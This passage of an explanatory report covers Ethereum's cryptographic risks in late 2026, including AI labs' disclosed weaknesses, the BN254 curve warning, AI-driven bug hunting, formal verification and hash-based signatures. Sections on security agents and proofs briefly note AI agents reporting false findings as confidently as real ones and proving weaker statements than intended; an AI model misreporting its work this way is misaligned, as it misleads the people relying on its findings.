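According to Soghoian, the security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, but pointed out that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They may call a scheme broken once someone finds an attack faster than the scheme was meant to allow, even if the attack still takes too much computation to run. For example, they could call a curve broken if an attack lowered its security from 128 bits to 110, though a million machines, each performing a trillion steps a second, would still need about 41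 million years to carry out that attack. An attack on P-256 also might not work on secp256k1, which is a different curve of the same size.

Other well-connected people disagreed about how alarmed to be. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the company had received a briefing and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. He later softened his advice to following the NSA's guidelines, according to Shostack (2026) in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices and called the matter a strategic priority, not an emergency. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly.

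The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets US civilian standards, was hardly more specific. On 3 December, NIST (2026) wrote that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing research that Anthropic had reported. Soghoian thinks NIST meant separate work that Anthropic had published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new standards. Outside cryptographers judged that work interesting but harmless to systems in use. If so, NIST had not publicly assessed the secret findings. It did promise a faster timetable for retiring the standards that quantum computers threaten, including those based on elliptic curves.

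### The laboratories' statement of 5 December

Three days after the agencies' notice, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately made such discoveries while testing unreleased models, finding weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", which rules out a software bug. The companies did not disclose the algorithms affected, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

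The companies did not name the affected schemes, but they recommended post-quantum cryptography because it relies on different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Post-quantum standards mainly replace RSA, elliptic curves and a related family called finite-field Diffie–Hellman, so the weaknesses probably affect at least one of these. Elliptic curves are therefore a serious candidate, but the recommendation does not single them out, let alone secp256k1.

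The statement is mildly good news for Keccak-256, the hash function the Foundation's researchers chose. NIST's main post-quantum standards use functions from the closely related SHA-3 family, so a serious weakness in their shared design would probably have affected the standards too.

The discoveries partly support the claim that a mathematical attack would come without warning. Nobody outside the laboratories appears to have expected these weaknesses, and no series of smaller public breaks preceded them. But the public got a warning because the companies deliberately looked for weaknesses and told the government, whereas an attacker would have had strong reason to keep them secret. Two companies made such discoveries independently within months, so others may be able to do the same. The companies pointed out that laboratories outside the United States were also doing such research.

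Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography was imminent. Their migration plans are consistent with that, but also suggest that they don't think they can wait long. They had expected the migration to take several more years and now intended to finish it in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done earlier. The companies know what the weaknesses are, and their deadline is more than two years earlier than Ethereum's. However, a company can order its engineers to replace its systems, while Ethereum has to persuade independent developers, operators and users.

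AI therefore appears to have threatened deployed cryptography before quantum hardware did, if a mathematical weakness counts as a threat even without a practical attack. It is still unknown whether AI will also be first to make forging Ethereum signatures practical. The weaknesses may not affect Ethereum's curves and may never lead to a practical attack. EconoTimes had likewise described the result behind Drake's December warning as not practical today. However, Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expected the attacks to improve, and the Foundation issued its warning about BN254 only a day after the laboratories' statement.

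On 3 December, a group of Bitcoin developers with the same incomplete information announced that post-quantum signatures were now their top priority. In their *Joint statement on post-quantum signature prioritization* (2026), they wrote that they were "not aware of any concrete attacks" and had no non-public information. Doubters can fairly cite this as evidence that experienced developers had seen no attack on the curve that Bitcoin shares with Ethereum. But they also wrote that "the time to act is now", and they planned to draft proposals by the end of January 2027 for payments that do not depend solely on elliptic curves.

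## The December 2026 warning about the BN254 curve

On 6 December 2026, a day after Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed their discoveries, Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso of the Ethereum Foundation published an advisory about BN254, an elliptic curve that many Ethereum applications use in their proofs. They told people to treat the curve as insecure and advised users of the privacy service Tornado Cash to withdraw their money, but they did not describe an attack. Later that day, Vitalik Buterin gave some of the background, which consisted of a disputed public estimate and some rumours.

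### Why so many applications use BN254

BN254 belongs to a family of curves that Paulo Barreto and Michael Naehrig described in 2005. The 254 is the length in bits of the prime used in its arithmetic. Programmers also call the curve alt_bn128 or BN256. Unlike secp256k1, it allows pairings, which let a smart contract check a long computation using a proof of a few hundred bytes.

Ethereum charges for each step a contract takes, in a unit called gas, and a pairing written as ordinary contract code would cost far too much. In October 2017, the Byzantium fork therefore built BN254 point addition, point multiplication and pairing checks into the clients. These changes came from EIP-196 and EIP-197, which *CVE-2025-30147* (Sanso, 2025) discusses in connection with a bug in the Besu client. Since a price cut in 2019, a check with four pairings has cost 181,000 gas, less than nine simple payments.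 BLS12-381, the curve that validators use, got similar support for contracts only in May 2025, so for more than seven years BN254 was the only practical choice for developers who wanted cheap pairing-based proofs on Ethereum.

Researchers lowered their estimates of BN254's security in 2016, before Ethereum supported the curve. The privacy-focused cryptocurrency Zcash later switched to BLS12-381 for that reason, as Zellic noted. But an attack would still have taken about 2¹⁰² steps, more than anyone could perform, so most applications on Ethereum had little reason to switch.

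In December 2025, the Foundation's *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) set a target of 128 bits of security for proofs of Ethereum's own blocks, because anyone who could forge such a proof could create tokens from nothing. By Zellic's estimate, BN254 was already 26 bits short of that target.

### What a forged proof would do to a shared pool

Tornado Cash keeps deposits of different sizes in separate pools, including one where everybody deposits exactly 100 ETH. The depositor's software picks a secret number and sends the contract a hash of it, which the contract adds to a list. To withdraw, the owner submits a SNARK proving that they know the secret behind one of the hashes, without revealing which one. The owner also submits a tag computed from the secret, so that the contract can refuse a second withdrawal of the same deposit. The contract then pays 100 ETH to any address the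 owner chooses.

A withdrawal doesn't reveal whose deposit is being paid out, so the contract depends entirely on the proof. Suppose ten people have deposited 100 ETH each and a forger withdraws 300 ETH with false proofs, leaving 700 ETH in the pool. The first seven depositors to withdraw get all their money back, and the last three get nothing. Until the money runs out, outsiders may not notice anything wrong, because a forged withdrawal looks like a genuine one.

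Something similar happened in early 2026 to FoomCash, a lottery that promoted itself as an improvement on Tornado Cash. It lost $2.26 million to forged proofs because its developers had skipped a step when setting up the proof checker, according to Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* (2026). The forger did not need to deposit anything first. The theft did not depend on a weakness in BN254, so more careful developers would have prevented it. If the curve itself failed, even contracts without such mistakes would be vulnerable.

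Torpey (2026) points out in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network’s Cryptography Is ‘No Longer Comfortably* that the warning concerned the proofs behind withdrawals, not the service's privacy features. A forged withdrawal does not reveal who made which deposit.

### What the Foundation told users

According to White in *Assume it's cooked*, Drake and Sanso wrote that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure" against attackers using non-quantum computers, but did not explain the weakness or say what resources an attacker would need to exploit it. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so its users can protect themselves only by withdrawing their funds. The advisory told them to do so over the coming weeks, but added "do not panic and do not rush".

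Two other privacy services, Railgun and Privacy Pools, also rely on BN254. White reports that Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time of the warning, Railgun about $87 million and Privacy Pools about $9 million. The $587 million total excludes other applications that use the curve, including some rollups.

Drake's own post was stronger. "Assume it is cooked," he wrote, meaning that well-resourced attackers could already carry out practical attacks. He saw a "material chance" that somebody could drain Tornado Cash with one forged proof, at a cost far below the hundreds of millions of dollars it held. He also connected the warning to the AI companies' discoveries, but Torpey found no public evidence that clearly links the two.

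The Foundation said the warning did not apply to Ethereum's base network or to ordinary wallets. That is correct for BN254, because accounts and validators use two other curves, and Ethereum clients support BN254 only so that contracts can use it.

*Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reported that the Foundation said the blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. *Tornado Cash Users Move Ether After BN254 Security Warning* (EconoTimes, 2026) described them as outside the warning's scope. The second description is more careful, because a weakness in BN254 doesn't show that the other two curves are secure. Within hours, Buterin had expressed doubts about one of them.

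### Buterin's estimate of 78 bits, and perhaps 60

Buterin said he knew of no new attack on BN254 and had no direct knowledge of what the companies had found. He put the curve's existing security at about 78 bits and guessed that the rumoured advances could lower it to near 60 bits.

The difference of 18 bits is a factor of 2¹⁸, or about 262,000. A million machines, each performing a trillion steps a second, would take about three and a half days to do 2⁷⁸ steps and about a second to do 2⁶⁰.

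Those times make both attacks look easy, but no real attacker has machines like that. A "step" in such estimates is also not a single operation of a processor. It may be a long calculation, or one that has to fetch data from a huge store. Bits of security therefore give a ratio between two attacks, and only if their steps cost about the same. To turn the ratio into a price, one has to know what a step costs, which Buterin did not say. The prices in the first column of this table are made up, to show how much depends on them:

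| Assumed price of an attack at 78 bits | Price at 60 bits | Would it pay to steal all of Tornado Cash's $491 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | About $3,800 | Only at 60 bits |
| $1 trillion | About $3.8 million | Only at 60 bits |
| $1 quadrillion | About $3.8 billion | No |

A thief would also struggle to sell that much stolen ether at full price, which lowers the most an attack could be worth.

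Going from the 102 bits Zellic had reported to 78 makes an attack about 17 million times easier, compared with 262,000 times for the further drop to 60. The rumours behind the 60-bit figure got most of the attention, but unlike them, the 78-bit estimate seems to have a public source that other cryptographers can examine.

### Objections to the estimate

Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, traced the 78-bit figure to CurveSmash, a website where people submit attacks on elliptic curves for scoring. He said the site had not accepted any of the submitted attacks, so the figure apparently rests on unconfirmed work.

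He also objected that the scores leave out the enormous amount of memory such an attack would need. For illustration, an attacker who had to store 2⁶⁰ numbers of 32 bytes each would need about 37 exabytes, while a million computers with a terabyte of memory each would have one exabyte in total. An estimate of 78 bits could therefore give the correct number of steps and still make the attack look much easier than it is.

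Of the advisory itself, Guillemet wrote: "The warning names no attack, no cost, no security level." He nevertheless considered it legitimate to warn users.

Neha Narula, who directs the Digital Currency Initiative at the MIT Media Lab, guessed that the warning came from somebody noticing the results on CurveSmash, not from a private disclosure to the Foundation about BN254. If she is right, outsiders can eventually check the basis for the warning, but it adds little to the evidence about what Anthropic and OpenAI found.

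Ariel Gabizon, a co-inventor of the widely used proof system PLONK, questioned the step from 78 to 60. He told Buterin that he did not see why BN254's existing weakness would add to a new attack on elliptic curves.

An attacker can choose the easiest method available, so a newly discovered weakness reduces security only if it allows an easier attack than those already known. The two weaknesses would compound only if the new discovery also made the existing attack easier, which does not happen automatically.

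That is possible, since different attacks can share some of their mathematics. But nobody could show that it had happened without knowing what the discovery was, and Buterin did not know. Gabizon's objection is therefore a good reason not to treat 60 bits as an estimate. It does not affect the 78 bits, which Guillemet questioned for other reasons.

Ian Miers, a cryptographer and co-inventor of Zcash, replied to Buterin, "This matches what I am hearing," but added that his information was third-hand. Their agreement is weak evidence unless they have separate sources. Miers also did not explain in his reply why the weaknesses would add up.

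### The lower rating for the validators' curve

Buterin's posts also covered BLS12-381, which secures validators' signatures and the commitments to blobs. He called the curve "maybe within nation-state reach" and in any case "no longer comfortably safe", as Halvorsen (2026) reported in *Buterin*. He did not say how many bits of security he thought it had left.

Buterin's evidence was again indirect. Torpey reports that he relied on informal networks of people with knowledge of the attacks, who pointed to a significant weakening of elliptic curves. Buterin said that these networks had correctly anticipated past revelations, but that nobody with direct knowledge was yet willing to "say useful things directly". He did not know how large the weakening was.

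A good record makes the rumours worth taking seriously. But the record is hard to judge without knowing how many of the networks' other rumours were false, and people tend to remember the ones that came true.

If the rumours are right, BLS12-381 would be a poor replacement for BN254. Zcash's switch to BLS12-381 dealt with a known weakness in BN254, but a discovery about elliptic curves in general could affect both. Developers who have to rewrite their contracts anyway might do better to move to STARKs, which rely only on hash functions, even though the proofs are larger and cost more to check.

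The two curves would also attract different attackers. A thief robbing Tornado Cash would want to spend less than the theft brought in. A government trying to disrupt Ethereum by forging validators' votes would not need to make a profit, so it might spend more on an attack than a thief would.

Validators, unlike Tornado Cash's users, have to wait for a hard fork. EconoTimes' *Buterin Flags Nation-State Risk to Ethereum Validator Signatures* (2026) reported that neither the successor scheme nor the deadline for moving to it had been decided. According to Buterin, developers had spent the previous five weeks reworking the roadmap to adopt hash-based cryptography as soon as practical, so they must have started around the beginning of November, well before the US agencies' notice. On the day of the warning, the Foundation said it was putting its resources into a faster transition, even if other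 projects suffered.

### The withdrawals, and whether the warning was reasonable

In about the first three hours after the advisory appeared, people withdrew over 5,000 ETH (about $7.4 million) from the two biggest Tornado Cash pools, Torpey reports. By the evening of 7 December, users had withdrawn more than $28 million, about 6% of the $491 million, according to figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis cited in *Tornado Cash users withdraw $28M of ETH since BN256 cryptography warning* (Harrison, 2026). Some of these users would have withdrawn anyway, and many who left their money in may have been following the advice not to rush.

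Withdrawing money from Tornado Cash was a sensible precaution even on weak evidence. Suppose the fee, the effort and the loss of the service are together as bad for a user as losing 1% of the deposit. If a forger empties the pool, the user loses the whole deposit, so withdrawing is worthwhile if the chance of theft is above 1%. Guillemet's objections are reasons to think an attack less likely, but they hardly justify confidence that the chance is below 1%. Users who withdraw can also deposit again later, but they would probably never recover stolen ether.

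A false alarm can still do harm. People who hurry may fall for a fake website, or withdraw to an address that others already associate with them, which would defeat the purpose of using the service. A warning can also start a run, because those who withdraw last bear the losses if someone has already stolen from the pool. The Foundation's request not to panic reduced these risks, but it fit poorly with Drake's use of the word "cooked". If nothing happens to BN254, users may take the next warning less seriously.

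The Foundation could have avoided part of the dispute by including the 78-bit figure in the advisory, along with its source and how uncertain it was. Tornado Cash's users could decide what to do without it. But a rollup's developers can replace their proof system, and have to choose between an emergency change and a careful one with time for testing. A hurried change could introduce the kind of mistake that ruined FoomCash, so it matters to them whether an attack costs thousands of dollars or billions.

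The case for acting on rumour is weaker for BLS12-381. Validators have no easy precaution to take in the meantime, and replacing their signatures means changing software that the whole network depends on. But the developers had already decided to make that change, so the rumours affect only how much testing and other work they should give up to finish it sooner.

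## AI and flaws in Ethereum's software

The Foundation's other AI-related reason for acting in November was that AI models had become good at finding software bugs, which stronger cryptography does not remove. Ten days earlier, Ethlabs' pqai27 proposal had also treated software weaknesses as a separate risk from faster attacks on the mathematics behind the cryptography, according to EconoTimes.

### How sound cryptography can fail

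A SNARK system turns each step of a computation into equations and accepts any numbers that satisfy them. Suppose it has to check the sum of two digits, a and b. The programmers write a + b = c + 10k, where c is the last digit of the sum and k is the carry. The system does all arithmetic on remainders after division by 23 (real systems use a much larger prime). For 2 + 2, the right answer is c = 4 and k = 0.

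The programmers also need a rule that k is 0 or 1. If they forget it, the system will also accept c = 5 and k = 16, because 5 + 160 = 165, which leaves a remainder of 4. It will then certify that 2 + 2 = 5. On a rollup, such a mistake could let someone create money from nothing, even though nobody has broken a hash function or found a flaw in the theory of SNARKs.

Ethereum's clients have had mistakes of this kind too. In 2025, Antonio Sanso described a bug in the client Besu, which failed to check that a point submitted by a contract lay on the curve BN254. Other clients made the check, so Besu could have accepted a transaction they rejected and fallen out of consensus with them. Besu's developers added the check in a new release.

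AI can find flaws in post-quantum code too. The security firm zkSecurity used AI to search CIRCL, Cloudflare's library of advanced and post-quantum cryptography, and found seven flaws worth reporting. Cloudflare has fixed all of them.

### The protocol security team

The Foundation's protocol security team looks for flaws in the software that runs the network and helps client teams fix them before anyone else finds them. Basis Desk reported in November that the team had doubled but did not give its size. A job the Foundation advertised in August, which gives some idea of the team's work, involved building tools for fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks), auditing code by hand and coordinating the disclosure of flaws, according to ThreatCluster's *Ethereum Foundation Enhances Security with New Protocol Researcher Role* (2026).

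The Foundation also pays outsiders for security work. In June, it hired the security company QED to build AI agents that look for flaws in four clients (Lighthouse, Prysm, Geth and Reth) and in the networking software libp2p, according to QED's *Building Security Agents for the Ethereum Protocol* (2026). The Ethereum Foundation's *ETH Rangers Program Recap* (2026) describes an earlier programme that gave stipends to independent researchers for security work that benefits Ethereum as a whole.

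Baxevanis (2026) explains in *The triage is the product* how the team itself uses AI. Many agents work on the same code at once and share notes through its version-control system. Some agents turn a vague worry into a testable claim, such as that one field of a message must always have a certain property. Others each take one claim, trace the relevant code and try to write a program that makes the real software fail. Other agents recheck the results, remove duplicates and look for areas not yet covered. A person decides what counts as a real flaw and when to disclose it.

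The team does not accept a finding until that program works for someone who did not write it. This rule catches many errors, which agents report as confidently as correct findings. For example, an agent may report a crash that happens only in a test version of the software, or one that depends on a value no outsider could supply.

The agents found real bugs. Unchained reported that the one the team has made public, in libp2p, could have taken a validator offline until its operator restarted it. Most of the agents' candidates, however, were wrong, duplicates or out of scope. Baxevanis did not publish the success rate, arguing that it would reflect the code under test more than the method. That is a fair point, but without the rate outsiders cannot judge how much the agents add to the team's older methods.

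### How AI has changed the search for flaws

In March 2024, the Ethereum Foundation disclosed a serious flaw that had threatened the network from the Merge until the Dencun fork, about 18 months later. AI has made such flaws easier to look for, including in old code. In March 2026, a researcher used AI to find a critical vulnerability in zcashd, a program that runs the Zcash network, according to Shielded Labs, an organisation that works on Zcash. The vulnerability had gone unnoticed for nearly six years. The same researcher and three others then found more flaws in zcashd and in a second Zcash client.

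Teku has the clearest figure for an Ethereum client. Its team handles roughly 100 vulnerability reports in a typical year, and Consensys' protocol lead, Kanchan Kaur, said the number had climbed sharply, according to EconoTimes. She gave no new total. The old rate was already about two reports a week for a team that also has to review code, test it and prepare forks. Consensys thought the workload might lead to mistakes.

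A rise in reports does not show an equal rise in flaws. zkSecurity says AI-written reports are flooding bug bounty programmes, which pay people for reporting flaws, and burying the valid reports. In an Anthropic project that Baxevanis cites, an agent produced about a thousand candidate bugs in Python software. It took ranking and expert review to pick out a top group, about 86% of which proved valid.

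The reports are also no longer mostly noise. *AI buries engineering teams in security fixes* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes maintainers at Google and at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, receiving reports of real flaws faster than they can fix them.

Smart contracts are an especially attractive target because attackers can profit directly from a flaw in one. In February, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests how well AI agents detect, patch and exploit flaws in Ethereum contracts (Carter, 2026, *Ethereum sees EVMbench launch as AI tested on EVM bugs*). OpenAI's best coding model at the time scored more than 70% on the exploit tasks, compared with about a third for GPT-5, which was only six months older. Much stronger models have come out since. The models tested did worse at finding every flaw in a contract. That gap favours attackers, because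 they need only one flaw and defenders need to find them all.

Clients seem to be harder targets. Before the Pectra fork of May 2025, the Foundation ran a contest with $2 million in prizes for finding bugs across several clients. For Besu, Cantina's *Ethereum Pectra Upgrade* lists two medium-risk findings, four low-risk findings and nothing more serious. Baxevanis likewise found that almost none of the agents' findings in mature, heavily audited code were confirmed when checked. The agents did better on code that fewer people had examined.

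A fix protects Ethereum only after node operators install it. Because the clients are open source, anyone can read the fix and may be able to work out what was wrong. Besu's developers therefore took a "patch-first" approach to several flaws in August, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Open-Source Ethereum Execution Client Hyperledger Besu Resolves Security Vulnerability*. AI makes the time before operators install a fix more dangerous by helping attackers understand the changes quickly.

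### When several clients help, and when they don't

Ethereum's best protection against an undiscovered bug is that independent teams have written different clients. On 4 December 2025, the day after the Fusaka fork, a bug overloaded nodes running Prysm, a client that somewhat more than a fifth of validators then used. The share of validators voting fell to about 75%, but finality needs only two-thirds, so the other clients kept Ethereum running normally for users while Prysm's developers dealt with the problem.

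If more than a third of validators had used Prysm, blocks would have stopped becoming final. A client used by more than two-thirds could do worse damage by accepting an invalid block, because its validators could make that block final. They would then risk their deposits by voting for the correct chain.

Having several clients also makes bugs easier to find. Zerouali's *Beacon Fuzz* describes a tool that gives the same input to different clients and compares the results. If the results differ, at least one client is wrong. The tool found differences in how clients processed the penalties for cheating validators.

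This protection fails when the teams make the same mistake. In February 2025, Geth, Nethermind and Besu all had the wrong address for one contract in their settings for Holesky, a test network. Most validators followed an invalid block, and the network took about two weeks to start finalising blocks again. Clients can also share components. Most consensus clients use the same library, blst, for BLS signatures, so a bug in it could affect nearly all of them.

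The new cryptography could increase this dependence. According to the Ethereum Foundation, about ten client teams were building from a common specification in early 2026. The Foundation was also developing signature and proving software for them to use. An error in the specification could reach every client, even if every team worked carefully. Teams that rely on the same few AI models to write and review code may also start to make and miss the same errors.

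Even fully independent clients offer less protection as bugs become easier to find. Suppose four clients each serve a quarter of validators, and each has the same chance of containing a bug that an attacker could use to take it offline. Blocks stop becoming final if at least two clients have one:

| Chance of such a bug in each client | Chance that finality could stop with four equal clients | Chance if everybody used one client |
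|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% | 5% |
| 20% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% | 69% | 50% |

At 5%, having four clients cuts the risk of an interruption by more than two-thirds. At 50%, it increases that risk, because the attacker has more programs to choose from. Four clients would still have advantages, since two failures would leave half the network running and three clients would have to make the same error to finalise an invalid block. But client diversity works best when serious bugs are rare, so it cannot replace finding and fixing them.

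### What formal verification can prove

Tests check a program on particular inputs. Formal verification instead proves that the program meets its specification for every possible input, as the Ethereum Foundation's *Formal Verification and the $20M zkEVM Initiative* explains.

A program that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing a billion pairs every second would take almost 600 years. A proof can cover them all with a general argument about how addition and carrying work. In the example of the two digits, an attempted proof would have failed at the step of showing that the equations allow only one answer, which would have exposed the missing rule about k.

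The Foundation is spending $20 million on a project to verify important cryptographic code, including the SNARK components that will combine validators' new signatures. Alexander Hicks, the Foundation researcher who leads the project, considers formal verification a necessity, according to the security firm Veridise. One grant pays for a detailed plan for verifying STIR and WHIR, two protocols used in hash-based proofs. Least Authority's *Advancing zkVMs with Formal Verification* presents the plan as the first step in that work.

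Nethermind, the company behind the client of the same name, helped verify parts of SP1, an existing proving system. It showed that the equations for 32-bit addition match a formal definition. Verifying all the processor instructions that SP1 supports remains a long-term goal. These proofs do not automatically carry over to leanVM, the proving system that the Foundation is building for signatures.

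The code also keeps changing. In *Verifying zkEVMs*, Hicks (2026) calls the stack his project has to verify "large, complex, and unstable". When developers rewrite a component to make it faster, someone may have to redo part of the proof.

AI is making proofs much cheaper to produce. In January, Justin Drake said that an AI had proved a difficult lemma, or intermediate result, about hash-based SNARKs in eight hours for $200, according to a report on the website of the exchange MEXC. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described how Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs ran to 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library. That is too much for anyone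 to read, but a small program can check the steps.

People still have to read the statement being proved. Baxevanis warns that an AI may prove a statement that is trivially true or weaker than its users wanted. For instance, someone could correctly prove that the faulty adding system always outputs a single digit, even though the system outputs 5 for 2 + 2.

A proof may also describe a simplified model of the software rather than the program people run. Baxevanis' agents found more flaws in code verified this way than in mature, heavily audited code. The Anthropic project reduced this mismatch by working on compiled code, the form that a computer executes. Even so, a proof about a signature program doesn't cover the networking code around it or the way a validator stores its keys. It also assumes that the hash function, Keccak-256, is strong. If Keccak-256 turned out to be weak, the signature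 scheme would be weak too, even if its code were perfectly verified.

### Adding new code while AI is finding flaws

The upgrade will replace code that people have examined for years with code that few people have seen. Accounts and validators cannot all move at once, so Ethereum will have both for a while. *A more secure Ethereum* rightly says that simplifying the protocol leaves less for attackers to exploit, but Ethereum gets that benefit only once developers remove the old code.

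New code gives defenders a big advantage because it protects no money until it goes live. They can search it with the same AI tools that attackers will use later and fix what they find without rushing operators into an update. The Ethereum Foundation plans to test and harden the cryptography for validators before releasing it. As a further safeguard, *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry* proposes that validators register their new keys in one fork and start signing with them several forks later, which would leave time to look for vulnerabilities.

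A faster schedule leaves less time to find bugs before an upgrade launches. The Foundation intends to work on several forks at once, and it has acknowledged that every extra feature competes for the same testing effort. AI can produce an almost unlimited number of possible bugs, but the number of people who can assess them grows slowly. The search must also continue after the upgrade goes live, because newer models may find flaws that earlier ones missed.

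AI therefore gives Ethereum a reason to migrate sooner, because it might lead to an attack on elliptic curves, but also a reason to test for longer, because it makes bugs easier to find. Early in 2026, the Foundation's post-quantum team warned that rushing to deploy immature cryptography "can introduce more risk than it removes". Doubling the security team helps only if the new members have time to examine the code before launch.

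Dropping other features from the coming forks is probably the safest way to save time. Client teams would have less new code to write, and the people who would have tested those features could work on the new signatures instead.

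## How signatures are built from hash functions

The signatures that would replace ECDSA and BLS can be built from a hash function alone. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport published the simplest version in 1979. Suppose Alice wants to sign a single bit, a 0 or a 1. She picks two random secrets, one for each value, and publishes their hashes as her public key. To sign a 1, she reveals the secret for 1. To check the signature, Bob hashes the secret and compares the result with the published hash. Nobody but Alice could have produced that secret, because anyone else would have had to recover it from its hash.

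Longer messages need a pair of secrets for every bit, but Alice can first hash any message down to 256 bits, so 256 pairs are always enough. If each secret and each hash is 32 bytes, her public key is 16,384 bytes and a signature is 8,192 bytes, compared with 65 bytes for the signature on an Ethereum payment today.

She can use her secrets only once. If she signs the two-bit messages 01 and 10 with the same secrets, she reveals all four, and a forger can then sign 00 and 11.

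### Signing with hash chains

Robert Winternitz suggested a way to make these signatures smaller. Alice starts with one secret for each digit of the message, hashes each secret repeatedly, and publishes the final values. To sign the digit 2, she reveals the value after two hashes, and Bob applies the remaining hashes to check whether he gets the published value.

A toy hash function shows the steps: square the number, add 7 and keep the remainder after division by 101. It turns 5 into 32, and 32 into 21. Anyone could reverse it by trying all 101 numbers, which is impossible with a real hash function. If digits run from 0 to 3, each chain needs three hashes. Alice uses chains A and B for a message of two digits, and chains C and D for a checksum:

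| Chain | Secret | After 1 hash | After 2 hashes | After 3 hashes (public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 32 | 21 | 44 |
| B | 12 | 50 | 83 | 28 |
| C | 30 | 99 | 11 | 27 |
| D | 40 | 92 | 88 | 75 |

To sign the digits 2 and 1, Alice reveals 21 from chain A and 50 from chain B. Bob hashes 21 once to reach 44, and 50 twice to reach 28. But a forger could also hash 21 once and claim that Alice signed 3 and 1.

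The checksum prevents this. It is the number of hashes Bob has left to do on chains A and B, which is 1 + 2 = 3. Alice writes it as two base-four digits, 0 and 3, and signs them by revealing 30 from chain C and 75 from chain D. Her whole signature is 21, 50, 30, 75.

For the forged message, 3 and 1, only two hashes would be left, so the checksum digits would be 0 and 2. The forger would need 88 from chain D. Alice has revealed only 75, which comes after 88, so the forger would have to reverse the hash function. Every other forgery fails for the same reason. Moving forward on A or B makes the checksum smaller, and a smaller checksum always requires moving back on C or D.

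Now suppose Alice mistakenly signs 1 and 3 with the same chains. The checksum digits are 0 and 2, so she reveals 32, 28, 30 and 88. The forger now has the missing 88 and can sign 3 and 1 with the values 44, 50, 30 and 88. Bob cannot tell that Alice never signed that message.

At full size, a 256-bit hash becomes 64 digits from 0 to 15, plus three checksum digits. The signature is 67 × 32 = 2,144 bytes, about a quarter of the size of Lamport's. Larger digits would shrink it further, but the work grows much faster than the savings. Digits from 0 to 255 cut the signature to 1,088 bytes but lengthen each chain from 15 hashes to 255.

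### A fixed sum instead of a checksum

Ethereum's planned scheme for validators drops the checksum. *Hash-Based Multi-Signatures for Post-Quantum Ethereum* (Drake, Khovratovich and colleagues, 2025) analyses a variant in which the message's digits must add up to a fixed target. If the target in the toy example were 3, the digits 2 and 1 would be valid but 3 and 1 would not. A forger who tried 3 and 0, which have the right sum, would have to move back on chain B.

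Most messages do not produce digits with the right sum, so the signer hashes the message together with a random number and tries new random numbers until the sum is right. Ethereum's devnets required 46 digits from 0 to 7 with a sum of exactly 200, according to *Exploring the Design Space for a Post-Quantum Public Key Registry*. If the digits are evenly distributed, about one attempt in 900 succeeds. Each attempt requires only a hash of the message.

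The designers deliberately set the target at 200, well above the average sum of 161. A higher sum means that the signer reveals values nearer the ends of the chains, which leaves fewer hashes for anyone checking the signature. Checking always takes 46 × 7 − 200 = 122 hashes on the chains, compared with 161 if the target were the average.

The random number also stops an attacker from preparing two messages with the same digits, having the validator sign one, and attaching the signature to the other. Without the random number, finding such a pair would take only about 2⁶⁴ steps.

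### Many one-time keys under one public key

A validator votes about 225 times a day and cannot publish a new key for each vote. Ralph Merkle solved this problem in his 1979 doctoral thesis. Suppose Alice prepares four one-time keys and hashes each one, giving h₀, h₁, h₂ and h₃. She hashes h₀ and h₁ together to get h₀₁, and h₂ and h₃ together to get h₂₃. Finally, she hashes h₀₁ and h₂₃ together to get the root of the tree. She publishes only the root.

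When Alice signs with the key behind h₂, she adds h₃ and h₀₁ to the signature. Bob works out the ends of the chains from her one-time signature and hashes them to get h₂. He combines that with h₃ to get h₂₃, then with h₀₁ to get the root. If Alice's key were not in the tree, he would get a different number.

Doubling the number of one-time keys adds one hash to each signature, so a tree with about a million keys adds only 20. The eXtended Merkle Signature Scheme (XMSS), published in 2011, combines Winternitz chains with such a tree. The owner can compute all the secrets from a single 32-byte seed instead of storing them separately.

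Its main weakness is that the owner must keep track of which one-time keys have been used. Someone who restores an old backup, or runs the same key on two machines, may use a one-time key twice without noticing.

The validators' scheme, leanXMSS, handles most of this bookkeeping by assigning each one-time key to a particular 12-second slot. A validator signs with the key for the current slot, and other nodes reject a signature made with another slot's key. Because validators vote only once per epoch and already face penalties for contradictory votes, a validator that follows today's rules already meets most of the new scheme's requirements.

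Running a validator on two machines at once becomes more dangerous, though. Today the owner risks a penalty. With leanXMSS, two different votes in the same slot could also reveal enough of the chains for an outsider to forge a third. The damage would stop at that slot, because the other one-time keys have their own secrets. A validator that proposes a block and votes in the same slot would need separate keys for the two, or one signature that covers both.

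### Key lifetimes, sizes and hash counts

Drake and colleagues tested keys that last for 2¹⁸ and 2²⁰ slots, or about 36 and 146 days. They used a laptop and a single processor core. These are their results for the longer-lived keys with the hash function SHA-3, a close relative of Keccak-256, and with the target set at the average sum:

| Bits per digit | Hashes per chain | Signature size | Data hashed to check a signature | Time to create the key |
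|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.03 KiB | 8.7 KiB | 66 seconds |
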